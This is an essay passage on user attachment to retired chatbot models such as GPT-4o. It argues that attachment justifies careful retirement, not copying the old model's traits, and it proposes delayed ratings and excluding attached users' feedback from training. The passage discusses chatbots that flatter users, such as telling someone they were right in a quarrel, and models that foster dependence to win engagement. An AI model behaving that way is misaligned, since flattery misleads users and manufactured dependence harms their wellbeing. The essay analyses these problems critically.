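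A third view holds that users' attachment to GPT-4o shows that removing it hurts them, and that this harm should be given some weight. It takes no position on whether the model was good for them. Keeman and Keeman describe a Harvard Business School study of the companion app Replika, which found that users were more satisfied with their AI companion than with most of their human relationships, including close friends. About 37% called it a partner, and many reported a sense of loss when an update changed it. Wu similarly argues that a technically better successor doesn't necessarily replace the old model for the people who used it. After the GPT-5 launch, Platformer concluded that AI companies should now treat grief over retired models as normal.

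Treating attachment as evidence of what a model ought to be like gives companies a reason to create dependence. If attachment creates a duty to keep a product running, the firm with the most dependent customers has the best argument for never changing anything, and more people become dependent in the meantime. By the same reasoning, the pain of withdrawal would count in favour of cigarettes. Users' distress at losing a model supports a duty to retire it carefully, with long notice, help in moving on, and perhaps continued access for existing users, but it gives no reason to make the next model equally hard to leave.

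Small details of how a chatbot relationship ends may matter. Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to their chatbot on the last day, and 44% did, although it took extra time. Among those who said goodbye to the most distant version, 15.8% felt worse afterward, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version.

### Asking later, and keeping old ratings out of new models

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing OpenAI's decision about which models people may use with its decision about whose reactions should shape the next model. Users' attachment to a model is relevant to both, but it is a much better reason to keep that model available than to make the next one like it.

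One way to improve training would be to ask users for ratings later. Suppose a developer compares a warm model with a cooler one and gives engagement and accuracy equal weight. As in Kirk's trial, the warm model leads on engagement by 11 points in the first conversation and by 4 in the twentieth. Suppose it is also 6 points less accurate, a figure invented for this example. The warm model then scores 5 points higher overall with first-day ratings, but 2 points lower with ratings from the end of the month.

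Delayed ratings could also cover more than enjoyment. In his August 2025 post, Altman suggested that ChatGPT could talk to users about how they were doing with their short- and long-term goals. A month after a conversation, a developer could ask users whether they had followed the advice, how it turned out, and whether they were glad to have spent that much time with the chatbot. It would be better to ask outside the chat, since people who see the model as a friend might not want to criticize it there. It would also be better to include people who had stopped using the model.

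Users' later answers can be wrong. If a chatbot convinces someone that they were right in a quarrel, they may still believe it a month later and be grateful for the support. The developer would therefore need some evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinion of the chatbot, such as whether the two people who quarreled are speaking again.

OpenAI could keep an old model available without letting it influence new ones. It would offer a fixed version to people who asked for it, and exclude their ratings of it and conversations with it from the training of other models. When choosing between new candidates, it would also ignore how often those users came back. Attached users would keep their companion, but their support for the model would no longer help its habits spread to new ones. OpenAI has not announced such a rule.

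This arrangement would cost money and leave people talking to a model with known faults. OpenAI could reduce the risk from those faults by rerouting only emergencies to a newer model and telling users when it did so. It could also close the old model to new users, so that fewer people would depend on it over time.

Keeping the ratings out would also lose useful information, since some people who preferred GPT-4o had found real faults in its successors. But OpenAI's staff could still read their complaints and act on the ones they found convincing. If a disabled user explains that GPT-5 is harder to follow because it leaves out steps, an engineer can fix that without making the model more flattering. The engineer can't tell from a thumbs-up for GPT-4o whether the user wanted the extra steps or the flattery.
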